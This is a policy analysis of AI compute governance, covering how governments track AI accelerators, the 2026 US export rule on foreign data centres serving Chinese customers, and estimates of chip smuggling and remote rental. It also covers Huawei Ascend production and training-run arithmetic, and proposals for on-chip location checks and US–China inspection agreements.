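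A government may know how many accelerators exist but not who has them, or who has them but not what they are computing. Suppose Nvidia sells 50,000 accelerators to a cloud company in Singapore, which installs them in Malaysia and rents them to a firm in Shanghai. Nvidia's accounts would show that the chips exist, and an inspector in Malaysia could confirm that they are there. But perhaps only the cloud company and its customer would know whether the chips are training a frontier model or recommending videos.

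Epoch AI separately estimates chips sold, owned and used, but its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers use by only five developers. Most frontier developers don't own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so a list of owners doesn't reliably show who is training models.

### From the foundry to the training run

| Step | Who learns what | What Washington can do if the chip is American-linked | If the chip is Chinese |
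|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry order | The factory sees the design and a customer's name | Require checks and reports | SMIC's order book stays in China |
| Chip sale | The seller knows the buyer | Read licence applications, ask Nvidia or AMD | Huawei has no reason to tell |
| Server assembly | The assembler knows the delivery address | Investigate American firms and their staff | The work mostly happens in China |
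| Customs | Officials see the declared goods and their value | Compare records, ask other governments for help | Only exports leave a foreign record |
| Data-centre operator | The operator knows which chips it has | Attach conditions to licences, press for inspections | Depends on the host country |
| Cloud customer | The provider knows who pays and could monitor the work | Require checks, collect intelligence | A Chinese provider answers to Beijing |

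A foundry can tell an accelerator from a phone chip, but it may not know who is really paying. Huawei exploited this when it used shell companies to get dies from TSMC. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) made foundries responsible for more of the due diligence. The law firm ArentFox Schiff says that BIS now presumes any logic chip made at the 16/14 nm node or below to be a controlled data-centre chip. There are three ways to overcome the presumption, one of which is for the designer to be on BIS's approved list. PolicyRisk's *Government Makes Computer Chip Exports Even More Bureaucratic Nightmare*, a critical summary of the rule, also lists quarterly reports among the foundries' new duties.

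Estimates of Nvidia's chip production can start from its published accounts. SMIC files no such reports on the chips it makes for Huawei, so estimates of Ascend production start from how much memory Huawei can probably get.

The difference is larger for sales. Nvidia has disclosed that its top four or five customers account for about half of its data-centre business, which helps analysts work out who owns its chips. For Huawei, Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) assigns every Ascend to "Chinese customers collectively", so an outsider can make a reasonable guess at how many Nvidia chips Microsoft owns, but not at how many Ascends Alibaba owns.

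Licences add information that the accounts don't contain. Under the conditions in Federal Register (2026) for selling H200-class chips to China, shipments to China and Macau can't exceed half the volume the seller ships to American users, and the buyer must screen its own customers to stop unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia has gone further and told cloud companies abroad to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. Nvidia would learn a good deal about who rents its chips by checking this, but it profits from every sale and may not want to look closely.

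Server makers know where the finished machines go. In the largest case so far, US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a company that allegedly couldn't have stored or used most of the servers it ordered. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that BIS had put a hold on shipments to this company long before the charges became public, so the US government sometimes knows much more than outsiders do. Prosecutors could build the case because Supermicro is American and its records and staff were within reach of US courts, unlike those of a Chinese company assembling Ascend servers in Shenzhen.

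Customs officers see what a shipper declares. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said Washington had asked the country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025). The minister said the worry was servers that "suddenly move to another ship". Published trade statistics are much less detailed, because their product codes don't separate AI accelerators from ordinary chips and computers, according to World Trade Atlas.

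Comparing two countries' trade records can reveal possible smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the $3.2 billion gap as consistent with smuggling, though it doesn't prove that the servers contained restricted chips. Ascend chips made and used in China don't appear in trade records because they don't cross a border.

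Someone can count the chips at a data centre. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia accelerators between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. It isn't known where the other roughly 50,000 are, and Epoch's estimate of smuggling allows that none went to China. The gap could be noticed only by comparing Nvidia's import figures with its count at the sites. Huawei presumably keeps similar records for its own customers, but the US government can't ask for them.

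### What the cloud provider knows

Cloud providers come closest to knowing how the chips are used. According to Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, they generally say they don't monitor customers' workloads, partly for privacy, but they have the technical means to do so. US surveillance law also lets the government collect information from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad.

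Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American companies, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. In principle, the US government could learn a lot by asking them. But ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports that none of the four main American cloud providers would say, when asked, what share of their computing power served Chinese companies. To King's knowledge, providers don't share this figure with the government either, if they track it (*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, 2026).

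Chinese firms have rented chips openly because it was legal until November. Tan reports that the Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 Blackwell chips, Nvidia's current generation, in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent agreed a $1.2 billion deal for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200s through a Japanese provider. Some Chinese customers have reserved capacity for five to seven years.

They could also have rented from data centres inside the United States. Tan thinks they mostly preferred Southeast Asia because the US government has more legal and practical power to collect intelligence at home. If so, they were already choosing suppliers partly based on what the US government could see.

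Even when a cloud provider knows a customer's name, a shell company can hide who owns the customer, and a virtual private network can hide where the customer is. A large user can also split its work among several providers so that none of them sees the total.

### The worldwide licence that BIS never enforced

BIS learns from each licence application who wants chips, how many and where they will go. The worldwide licence requirement in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have produced many more applications, despite exceptions for close allies and other approved buyers. Companies would have had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

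Countries in the rule's middle tier, which ranged from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, could each have imported chips with a combined TPP of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) explains that a country could have doubled its limit by aligning its controls with American ones, and that cloud companies vetted by the US government could have built data centres there that did not count towards the limit.

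The Semiconductor Industry Association objected that the rule was far too broad because it covered "mainstream computing products," including consumer products and older chips, regardless of their use or the size of the cluster (SIA, 2025). The association had sales to protect, but this breadth could also have made the information less useful. Tan cites official audits that found BIS already stretched by checking hardware exports, and the agency might have struggled to pick out the important cases from many routine applications.

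BIS never enforced any of this, and the rule that formally ended it in November 2026 requires licences in far fewer cases.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS issued the new rule but describes it as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). A Council on Foreign Relations fellow told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that they had never seen this before. The rule is "interim final", which lets an agency act first and take comments afterwards (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

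The rule refers to "super intelligence", or "SI", because a recent executive order told agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". Its "advanced SI semiconductors" are ordinary AI accelerators.

The main new requirement concerns data centres that serve Chinese customers. Anyone exporting, re-exporting or transferring accelerators now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre, in any country, that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is headquartered there. Group D:5 has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea.

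"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. That is about 760 H100s, at about 15,800 TPP each, or 222 of Nvidia's current B300s, at about 54,000 TPP each. The B300s would fill just over three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips, so the threshold covers much smaller projects too. If INF Tech's 2,300 chips are B200s, which are each about two and a half times as fast as an H100, they total seven or eight times the threshold. Tencent's 15,000 B200s total about fifty times the threshold.

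A low threshold makes it harder to split a large project across data centres. To rent the equivalent of 50,000 H100s without any site exceeding the threshold, a Chinese lab would need at least 66 data centres. BIS also counts "linked" data centres together, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. Connecting 66 sites for one training run could well make them linked. A lab could more easily stay below the threshold by running many small, unrelated jobs at separate sites.

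The licence requirement can also begin after the sale. Suppose a Japanese data centre buys 2,000 B300s for European customers and later offers 300 of them to a company in Hangzhou. Those 300 have a combined TPP of 16.2 million, so the operator needs a licence, even if it bought the chips second-hand. It wouldn't need one to offer 200, which have a combined TPP of 10.8 million. The de minimis rule doesn't remove the requirement, because BIS still controls the American chip when it is inside a foreign-made server.

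The rule is still formally a control on chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that BIS has narrowed, but not entirely abandoned, its older view that cloud computing isn't an export. The rule refers to overseas data centres, so renting computing power from a data centre in the United States appears to remain outside it. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill to cover both, had passed the House by May 2026 but wasn't law.

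BIS will consider applications to serve Chinese customers case by case, with no policy of refusing them. From each application, even one it approves, BIS will learn who the customer is and roughly how much computing power it wants. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster adds that the rule contains "contestable assertions" about whether some of those earlier arrangements were legal.

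BIS makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks products for an online shop or posts for a social network, because it reasons that they don't pose the same security threat. But the same accelerators could also train a language model, so someone has to know what the customer is doing with them. The exception therefore gives cloud providers a reason to check how customers use their chips, which they have mostly chosen not to do so far.

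The second requirement is the country licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. American-owned buyers are exempt only if the supplier files monthly reports, so BIS will have a running record of their shipments too. The exemption covers only the country licence, so an American cloud company in Malaysia would still need permission to receive accelerators for large Chinese customers. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new licence requirements.

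The third change tightens the presumption for foundries and packaging companies. Chip designers now have fewer ways to overcome it if they or their ultimate parent are in a country that needs a licence for accelerators. Previously, designers in third countries could use a fast track through an approved packaging company. 이 (2026) explains in the South Korean report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that Washington has sharply restricted this route to stop Chinese firms from ordering chips through paper companies. The report expects Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging firms to suffer. For BIS, the change means that more designers will have to identify themselves before a factory ships their chips.

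*B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports that within a week of the rule taking effect, Asian data centres were looking for American customers and the rental price of B300s was falling. This suggests that Chinese customers had been using a good part of the data centres' capacity, though a week of prices is weak evidence. It is too early to know how many data centres will apply for licences and how many will drop their Chinese customers.

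### How much has gone unseen?

Estimates of smuggling and of remote use are both very uncertain. Most of them use H100 equivalents:

| What | Estimate by | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled into China in 2024 | CNAS | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| Smuggled through 2025 | ChinaTalk | 452,000 H100 equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Smuggled through 2025 | Epoch AI | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |
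| Rented outside China | ChinaTalk | 1.03 million H100 equivalents | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Rented outside China | King | Around 670,000 H100 equivalents | 670,000–9 million |

These five estimates partly depend on one another. ChinaTalk built on the figure from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), and Epoch used parts of the same work. CNAS called some of its market data patchy and likely unreliable. Epoch's biggest problem is that nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Public allegations add up to almost 300,000 H100 equivalents, and Epoch's range assumes that authorities and journalists have found between 10% and 80% of the total.

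King's 9 million is an upper limit, roughly all the computing power in the world that was available to rent. King considers a figure near 670,000 more likely, but the gap between the two suggests how little outsiders know about cloud customers.

Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have relied mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced models. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese firms can use rented computing power for large training runs, because of the delay in communicating with distant data centres. This seems wrong, or at least overstated. The chips in a training run mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, so a slow connection to China shouldn't matter much.

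ChinaTalk estimates China's computing power from all sources at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Only about a third of that came from chips designed by Chinese companies. Smuggled and rented chips, nearly all of them American designs, made up about half. So American chips that the US government lost track of or never asked about have so far been a larger gap in its knowledge than Chinese chips.

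That may change as Huawei makes more chips. Epoch AI expects it to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s this year, which is small beside Nvidia's output but many times what one frontier training run needs. Huawei's customers will use most of these chips for other things, and DeepSeek's failed attempt in 2025 shows that training on Huawei's Ascend chips is hard. If a Chinese lab does get a large Ascend cluster to work, governments won't see it in Nvidia's sales figures or BIS's licence files.

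### What outsiders can see without cooperation

A data centre big enough to train a frontier model is hard to hide from a satellite. Images can show the buildings going up, the cooling equipment and the grid connection, which an analyst can use to estimate how much power the site could use. Power limits how many chips the site can run, but the same electricity supports much less computing on Huawei's Ascend chips than on Nvidia's, so the analyst also needs to know which chips the site uses. Epoch could estimate the computing capacity of Huawei's large site in Inner Mongolia partly because it knew that the site uses Ascends. Neither the images nor the power use would show which models the site trains, or for whom. A lab could also spread a training run over several ordinary-looking sites, though this would slow the training somewhat.

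Procurement records name actual buyers. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, hidden inside much larger contracts. In trade data for 2023–25, it found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. The Supermicro indictment alone alleges almost 200 times that amount. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem. They are better evidence of how chips travel and who receives them than of how many there are.

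Company disclosures are better for estimating totals. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* uses earnings reports and other company statements to estimate how many accelerators each designer has sold. Some Chinese chip firms plan to list on a stock exchange, and ChinaTalk expects their prospectuses to reveal more about shipments, which could make a Chinese supply chain easier to see as it grows. Huawei, the most important firm in that supply chain, has no plan to list and no outside shareholders to inform.

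China's models are also evidence of how much compute it has. A second ChinaTalk article, also titled *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, estimated the compute needed to train and serve those models at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, the same as the count of chips. The two analysts didn't compare numbers until they had finished. Their agreement is encouraging, but the second analyst admits to guessing a lot and thinks both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

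Governments can judge a model's performance only after training is over, and even then it is ambiguous evidence of the chips used, because a lab with better methods can get the same result from fewer chips. A strong new model from Hangzhou might be the result of a hidden cluster, a rented cluster in Malaysia or a clever algorithm. If the lab doesn't release the model, outsiders can't test it.

### Visible to whom?

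Beijing can probably see much of what Washington can't. Legal imports are the clearest case, because Nvidia needs China's approval as well as America's, so Chinese officials know about the chips before they arrive. The Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington says Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s by early March 2026, when it reportedly stopped production to wait for Chinese import approvals.

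Beijing may see much of the smuggling too. Selling export-controlled American chips isn't illegal inside China, so dealers there have less to hide. The $3.2 billion of servers missing from Malaysia's export records also appears in China's import records. The Chinese government finances much of the domestic chip industry and steers its customers, so it presumably knows roughly what SMIC and Huawei produce.

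There may be an official total. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's count pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. That total would be about 800,000 H100 equivalents if officials counted 8-bit operations, or about 1.6 million if they counted 16-bit ones. The second figure is close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China, but this could be a coincidence, and outsiders can't check how officials counted.

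Beijing also has incomplete information. When ByteDance trains a model in Malaysia, the local operator and perhaps Washington may know things that Chinese officials don't, unless ByteDance tells them. Chinese companies may also be reluctant to report how much they still depend on American chips, because Beijing discourages buying them. Chinese officials can't tell what each lab is training just from knowing where the chips are, but they can demand answers from labs in China much more easily than Washington can.

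Countries that host data centres may have information that the US government lacks. If Egypt accepts Huawei's bid, for example, the Egyptian government will know exactly how many Ascend chips it has, but the US government may learn the number only if Egypt shares it.

Tan raises the possibility that open cloud access may have let American intelligence agencies see what Chinese developers were doing, and that the November rule would give this up by closing that access. A lab that loses its rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia might train a weaker model or none at all, which is what BIS wants. But if it moves to Ascends in Inner Mongolia, the Chinese government could watch the training run from the start, while the American government might not hear of it until the lab released the model. Nobody outside government can say how much American agencies learned from the cloud, so the size of the loss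 is hard to judge.

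## Does compute governance still work with two chip supply chains?

A separate Chinese supply chain weakens some premises of compute governance much more than others. A training run on Huawei Ascend chips in Inner Mongolia needs at least as much hardware as one on rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia, but a different government can count the chips or refuse to supply them.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave an early statement of those premises. They rated computing power, data, algorithms and skilled people on four questions:

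- Can outsiders detect it?
- Can a government keep it from someone?
- Can anyone measure how much of it there is?
- Do only a few suppliers control it?

Computing power rated high on all four, and none of the other inputs rated high on any. A government also has to trace chips after the first sale, because a count soon goes out of date if owners can move them. Sastry and colleagues warned that the concentration of suppliers could change.

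Detection and measurement still work fairly well. Satellites can spot a huge data centre in China as easily as anywhere else, and an inspector could count Huawei's Ascend chips as easily as Nvidia's, although only the Chinese government can send an inspector there.

A second supply chain most weakens Washington's ability to withhold chips. Washington can't keep an Ascend chip from a Chinese lab once Huawei has made it, and BIS's November rule on foreign data centres doesn't help, because the rule relies on controlling exports of chips under American jurisdiction. Washington can still withhold some of what Huawei needs to make Ascends, such as foreign memory or the servicing of SMIC's machines, but it loses one of these options each time a Chinese supplier produces a good enough substitute. Beijing, meanwhile, gains the power to decide which Chinese labs get chips.

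Chip tracing was weak even when nearly all the chips were American. *5G CATS* (2026), a technical proposal for tracking accelerators, points out that export controls govern sales but don't verify where chips end up. On 1 October 2026 US authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, for allegedly using false paperwork to send more than $300 million worth of Nvidia servers to China. Investigators in such cases have had to reconstruct the route from shipping and payment records, months or years later, and they can't do even that for a chip made and used in China.

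Chip production is still concentrated, but now in two supply chains. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and most advanced packaging in 2025, by value. The Chinese chain also depends on a few firms, mainly SMIC, CXMT and Huawei. It may be becoming less concentrated, since SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Huawei is building its own chip factories, some of which export controls don't cover.

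*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares AI chip production with nuclear technology. Each type of equipment that the main group of nuclear exporters controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. If China added as many firms again at each of those steps, there would be two to six per step, still no more than for the nuclear equipment with the fewest manufacturers.

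### How many Ascends does one training run need?

Governments have often used 10²⁶ operations as the size at which a training run deserves extra scrutiny. Suppose a Chinese lab wants to do a run of that size in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. If each chip can do 800 trillion operations a second and achieves 35% of that on average, over the whole run it does

**800 trillion × 0.35 × 8.64 million ≈ 2.4 × 10²¹ operations**

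Dividing 10²⁶ by this gives about 41,000 chips.

Both assumptions slightly favor Huawei. *Ascend to Science* (2026), a study of the chips' use in scientific computing, gives the Ascend 910C a peak of 378.9 trillion 16-bit operations a second per die. The chip has two dies, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), so its peak is about 758 trillion and the run needs 43,600 chips. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports that Huawei reached 30%, rather than the assumed 35%, when it trained a large model on about 6,000 Ascends. At 30%, the run needs about 51,000 chips.

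Even 30% utilization may be hard to sustain, because chips spend more time waiting for one another as a cluster grows, and this cluster would be more than eight times the size of Huawei's. Huawei started at 18.9% on 4,000 chips, and at that rate the run would need about 81,000. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 shows that having enough chips doesn't guarantee a finished model.

At 30%, runs of other sizes compare with this year's expected production of 430,000 910Cs as follows:

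| Training run | Operations | 910Cs for 100 days | Share of 2026 production |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU threshold for "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ | 5,100 | 1% |
| The run above | 10²⁶ | 51,000 | 12% |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 255,000 | 59% |
| A 2026 frontier model | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 660,000 | 154% |

The figure for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, is the largest that Epoch AI considers known. The last row is a guess from the forum LessWrong, where *Model size scaling in 2023 2031* gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ for what was probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to *My picture of the present in AI*, 200,000 H100s drawing about 300 megawatts would do that many 8-bit operations in three months at 40% of their peak speed.

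A run of 10²⁶ operations is no longer at the frontier. The first model above that size was Grok 3 in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. So Huawei makes more than enough chips for a Chinese lab to match the largest runs of early 2025. Matching this year's largest would take more 910Cs than Huawei makes in a year. A lab could in principle also use chips made in 2025, when Epoch AI estimates Huawei produced 800,000 Ascends, but Chinese companies would have to stop using most of them for anything else.

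The 910C is also a poor example of an independent chip, since it depends on foreign memory. The newer Ascend 950DT does 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so a lab training in 8-bit arithmetic would need about 39,000 of them. Epoch expects 240,000 with Chinese memory this year, if Chinese factories are producing that memory in volume.

A training run needs a certain number of chips, whatever share of the world's total they make up, so Huawei could support large runs even though its position looks hopeless as a share of Nvidia's, the usual measure. The 51,000 Ascends are equivalent to about 40,000 H100s, less than 0.2% of Nvidia's output this year. If Huawei had only Chinese memory in 2028 and fell to 1% of Nvidia's output, its production that year could still support about 25 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ operations.

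The number of chips needed for a given ability also falls every year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed to reach a given level by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. A model that takes 51,000 Ascends today would take 17,000 next year at the slow end and 850 at the fast end.

### Should governments protect the bottleneck?

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival and wants governments to keep the option of stopping AI development. The plan would ban training runs above a set size, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory to ensure they go only to those data centres. The tracking is manageable only because so few factories make the chips. Barnett therefore calls concentrated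 production a "governance asset" and supports export controls on chipmaking tools to keep it concentrated. At a minimum, Barnett argues, governments should let the tools spread only to countries likely to comply with a future agreement.

It isn't obvious what this means for China. Barnett hopes to build the plan around an agreement between the United States and China, which would make China one of the countries expected to comply. Barnett also doesn't discuss whether controls on tools have encouraged a second supply chain.

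Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would sell advanced AI chips only to countries that an international agency certifies as regulating frontier AI properly. Countries would join to keep getting chips. Belfield grants that such an agreement would encourage smuggling, training methods that need fewer chips, and "indigenous compute supply chains". But Belfield argues that existing export controls already encourage all three, that smuggling was relatively small, and that home-grown production was "years if not decades away".

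That was in September 2024, and smuggling has since turned out to be large enough to matter. Belfield's forecast for Chinese production looks better when judged against Nvidia's output, which Huawei won't match this decade. But China took only about two years, with some help from foreign memory, to have enough chips for a single run of 10²⁶ operations.

The offer of chips would also be less attractive to a country that could get them from Huawei. For now, that is mainly China, which Belfield didn't expect to join anyway. Malaysia and Egypt can't yet get Huawei's Ascend chips in quantity, so they would still benefit from membership.

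Critics of broad controls think Washington is eroding the dependence on American chips that gives its rules their force. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said of the company's position in China that "we have now dropped to zero", according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Huang wants to sell more chips, and Beijing's discouragement of purchases accounts for part of the fall. Still, Washington can't threaten to cut off a Chinese lab's supply from Nvidia if the lab buys nothing from it. The critics also have some support from a game-theory model by Yoon and colleagues, described in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). In the model, very strict controls backfire by speeding up the rival's innovation, while very loose ones invite evasion. The model shows that these outcomes are possible, but not where today's controls fall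 between the two extremes.

### A lead or the power to stop

Some of this disagreement is about how soon China's chip industry will stop depending on foreign suppliers, and evidence could settle that part. Everyone involved could accept measurements such as how many accelerators China makes without foreign memory in 2028, or how long SMIC's machines run without ASML's engineers.

But people also disagree about what the controls are for, and more evidence wouldn't settle that. Officials such as Jake Sullivan wanted as large a lead as possible, and by that standard the controls are a success if Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Barnett wants governments to be able to stop dangerous training everywhere, and 4% is far too much for that, because a small part of that computing power is enough for a large training run that nobody outside China can monitor. Nvidia and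 ASML want to sell their products, and presumably would even if the controls were working perfectly.

A lead in AI can be a way of governing it, at least for a while. Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that if strong chip controls and very good security around model weights preserved the American lead, the US government could control frontier development through domestic law and might not need an international agreement. The estimates for this year's largest training runs suggest that the United States is still roughly in this position, because a Chinese lab would struggle to match those runs on Ascend chips alone.

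How long an American lead in computing power helps depends on whether a model is dangerous only while it is near the frontier or whenever it passes a fixed level of ability. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think it is probably enough to govern the frontier as it moves, because whoever has the most computing power can use its stronger models to defend against weaker ones. Barnett worries about any model above a certain level of ability. Once such a model exists, its developer can't prove to other governments that it has deleted every copy. If Barnett is right, an American lead only postpones the problem until a cluster of Huawei's Ascend chips can train the same model. Nobody knows whether defences will keep up as Aarne and Petrie expect, and it seems unwise to rely on it.

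### Narrower rules and agreed rules

One remedy is to narrow the controls. Belfield wants rules that cover only the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. These AI chips are less than 1% of the chips made on the finest processes and about one in 400,000 of all chips. The present rules go much further in places. The footnote 4 rule, for example, requires a licence for a washing-machine chip. Exempting such chips would not help anyone train a frontier model, and it would give ordinary chip firms less reason to look for factories without American tools.

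But narrower rules would do little to bring back Chinese dependence. Even the narrowest version would cover AI accelerators, which Huawei is trying to replace. Beijing would also have to believe that Washington, which has repeatedly widened the rules over several years, wouldn't do so again.

Controls agreed with allies take away a toolmaker's reason to remove American parts, as Dutch law already does for ASML. Belfield points out that the chip controls already rely on Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. But agreement takes time and usually produces looser rules, so members of Congress wrote the MATCH Act to force a decision. Agreed controls also don't slow Chinese factories from replacing foreign tools with domestic ones, since they too leave those factories with fewer foreign tools to buy.

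### Chips that report on themselves

Another idea is to build the checks into the chip. The simplest is a location check, which works because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a mathematical challenge that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, and no chip there could reply in under 25 milliseconds.

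Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, and Nvidia's H100 already has suitable security hardware. But each chip proves its identity with a secret key, and Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

Checking what a chip is computing is much harder. Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy using data on power use and network traffic, but nobody in those tests tried to hide it. Ansari finds no working prototype of a tamper-resistant meter that counts a chip's operations. The H100's existing security features can verify the work of a single chip, but a frontier training run uses tens of thousands.

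Ansari cites an estimate that the more ambitious mechanisms need 18 months to four years of development, then another four years to spread through the world's data centres. Starting from April 2026, they would be in place between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari expects chip production to stay concentrated enough to impose such features until some time between 2032 and 2036, so they may arrive only just in time, or too late. This timetable applies only to American chips. The US government has no way to make Huawei add these mechanisms to its Ascend chips, and Aarne and Petrie concede that nothing would stop a country with its own chip industry from leaving them out.

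On-chip checks might send some customers to Huawei. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, and Nvidia denied there were any. A compulsory location check would make such suspicions much easier to believe. Ansari expects importing countries to object most to features that let a foreign government switch a chip off, because these would give a few chip-making states control over everyone else's infrastructure. Chips that only report their location are less threatening, but some governments could still dislike them enough to prefer Huawei's Ascend chips, much as some buyers avoided American satellite parts because of ITAR.

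### Counting both supply chains

If Washington can't impose checks on Chinese chips, Beijing would have to agree to them. Scher and Thiergart ask how each government could verify that the other was keeping an agreement on AI. Most of the technology they discuss needs years of work, but physical inspection could begin at once. Inspectors would visit the declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. Scher and Thiergart would rather follow chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, partly because a lab can spread one training run over many sites.

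Aarne and Petrie would add a register of chip factories and of some chipmaking machines, with random visits to check that no production line is making unregistered AI chips. They also describe an accelerator that two hostile blocs could both trust. Each bloc would make its own security processor, both processors would check the same work, and the device would lock if their results differed. They think this would work best with a small number of blocs, "ideally two".

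Two supply chains with few factories each would suit such an agreement well, because inspectors could check one firm's records against another's. Suppose CXMT's records show that it shipped enough memory for 300,000 accelerators, but Huawei has registered only 250,000. The 50,000 missing accelerators would be about enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations, so Huawei would have to show where the memory went. Inspectors could repeat the check with SMIC's wafers. They would also get some warning, because a wafer takes about eight months to become a finished Ascend, compared with three months for similar chips from TSMC, according to a JP Morgan estimate reported by Tom's Hardware.

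The US government can do none of this without Beijing's consent. If it acts unilaterally, it matters a great deal whether SMIC's machines contain American technology, because that technology gives Washington a legal claim over the product and a supplier it can question, whereas under an agreement it would hardly matter.

An agreement would have serious gaps. Barnett thinks tracking new chips would be considerably easier than finding those already sold, and smuggled chips may have no reliable records. On Epoch's central estimate, the Nvidia chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 would be enough for about 16 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations each. These chips should matter less as they age, unless better training methods keep them useful for longer. Either government might also refuse to let inspectors into military data centres.

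Random checks can't find an undeclared factory, but an advanced chip factory is very hard to hide during construction, and Ansari thinks existing technology makes it possible to monitor for new ones. Exports would also complicate verification. Scher and Thiergart point out that verification is easier when fewer governments have to take part, and each country that buys Ascends in quantity would add another.

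Politics is probably the largest obstacle. Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's nuclear sites despite deep distrust, but doubts that today's leaders would accept anything similar for AI unless they became much more worried about it.

Export controls make inspections even harder to negotiate, because BIS could use an inspector's list of SMIC's machines, spare parts and suppliers to identify exactly what to restrict next. Beijing therefore has good reason to refuse inspections while Washington is still tightening the controls. Washington could offer to relax some of them in return for access. Beijing has more reason to accept that offer now, while Huawei still needs foreign memory and SMIC still needs ASML's engineers, than it will once Chinese firms can replace both.
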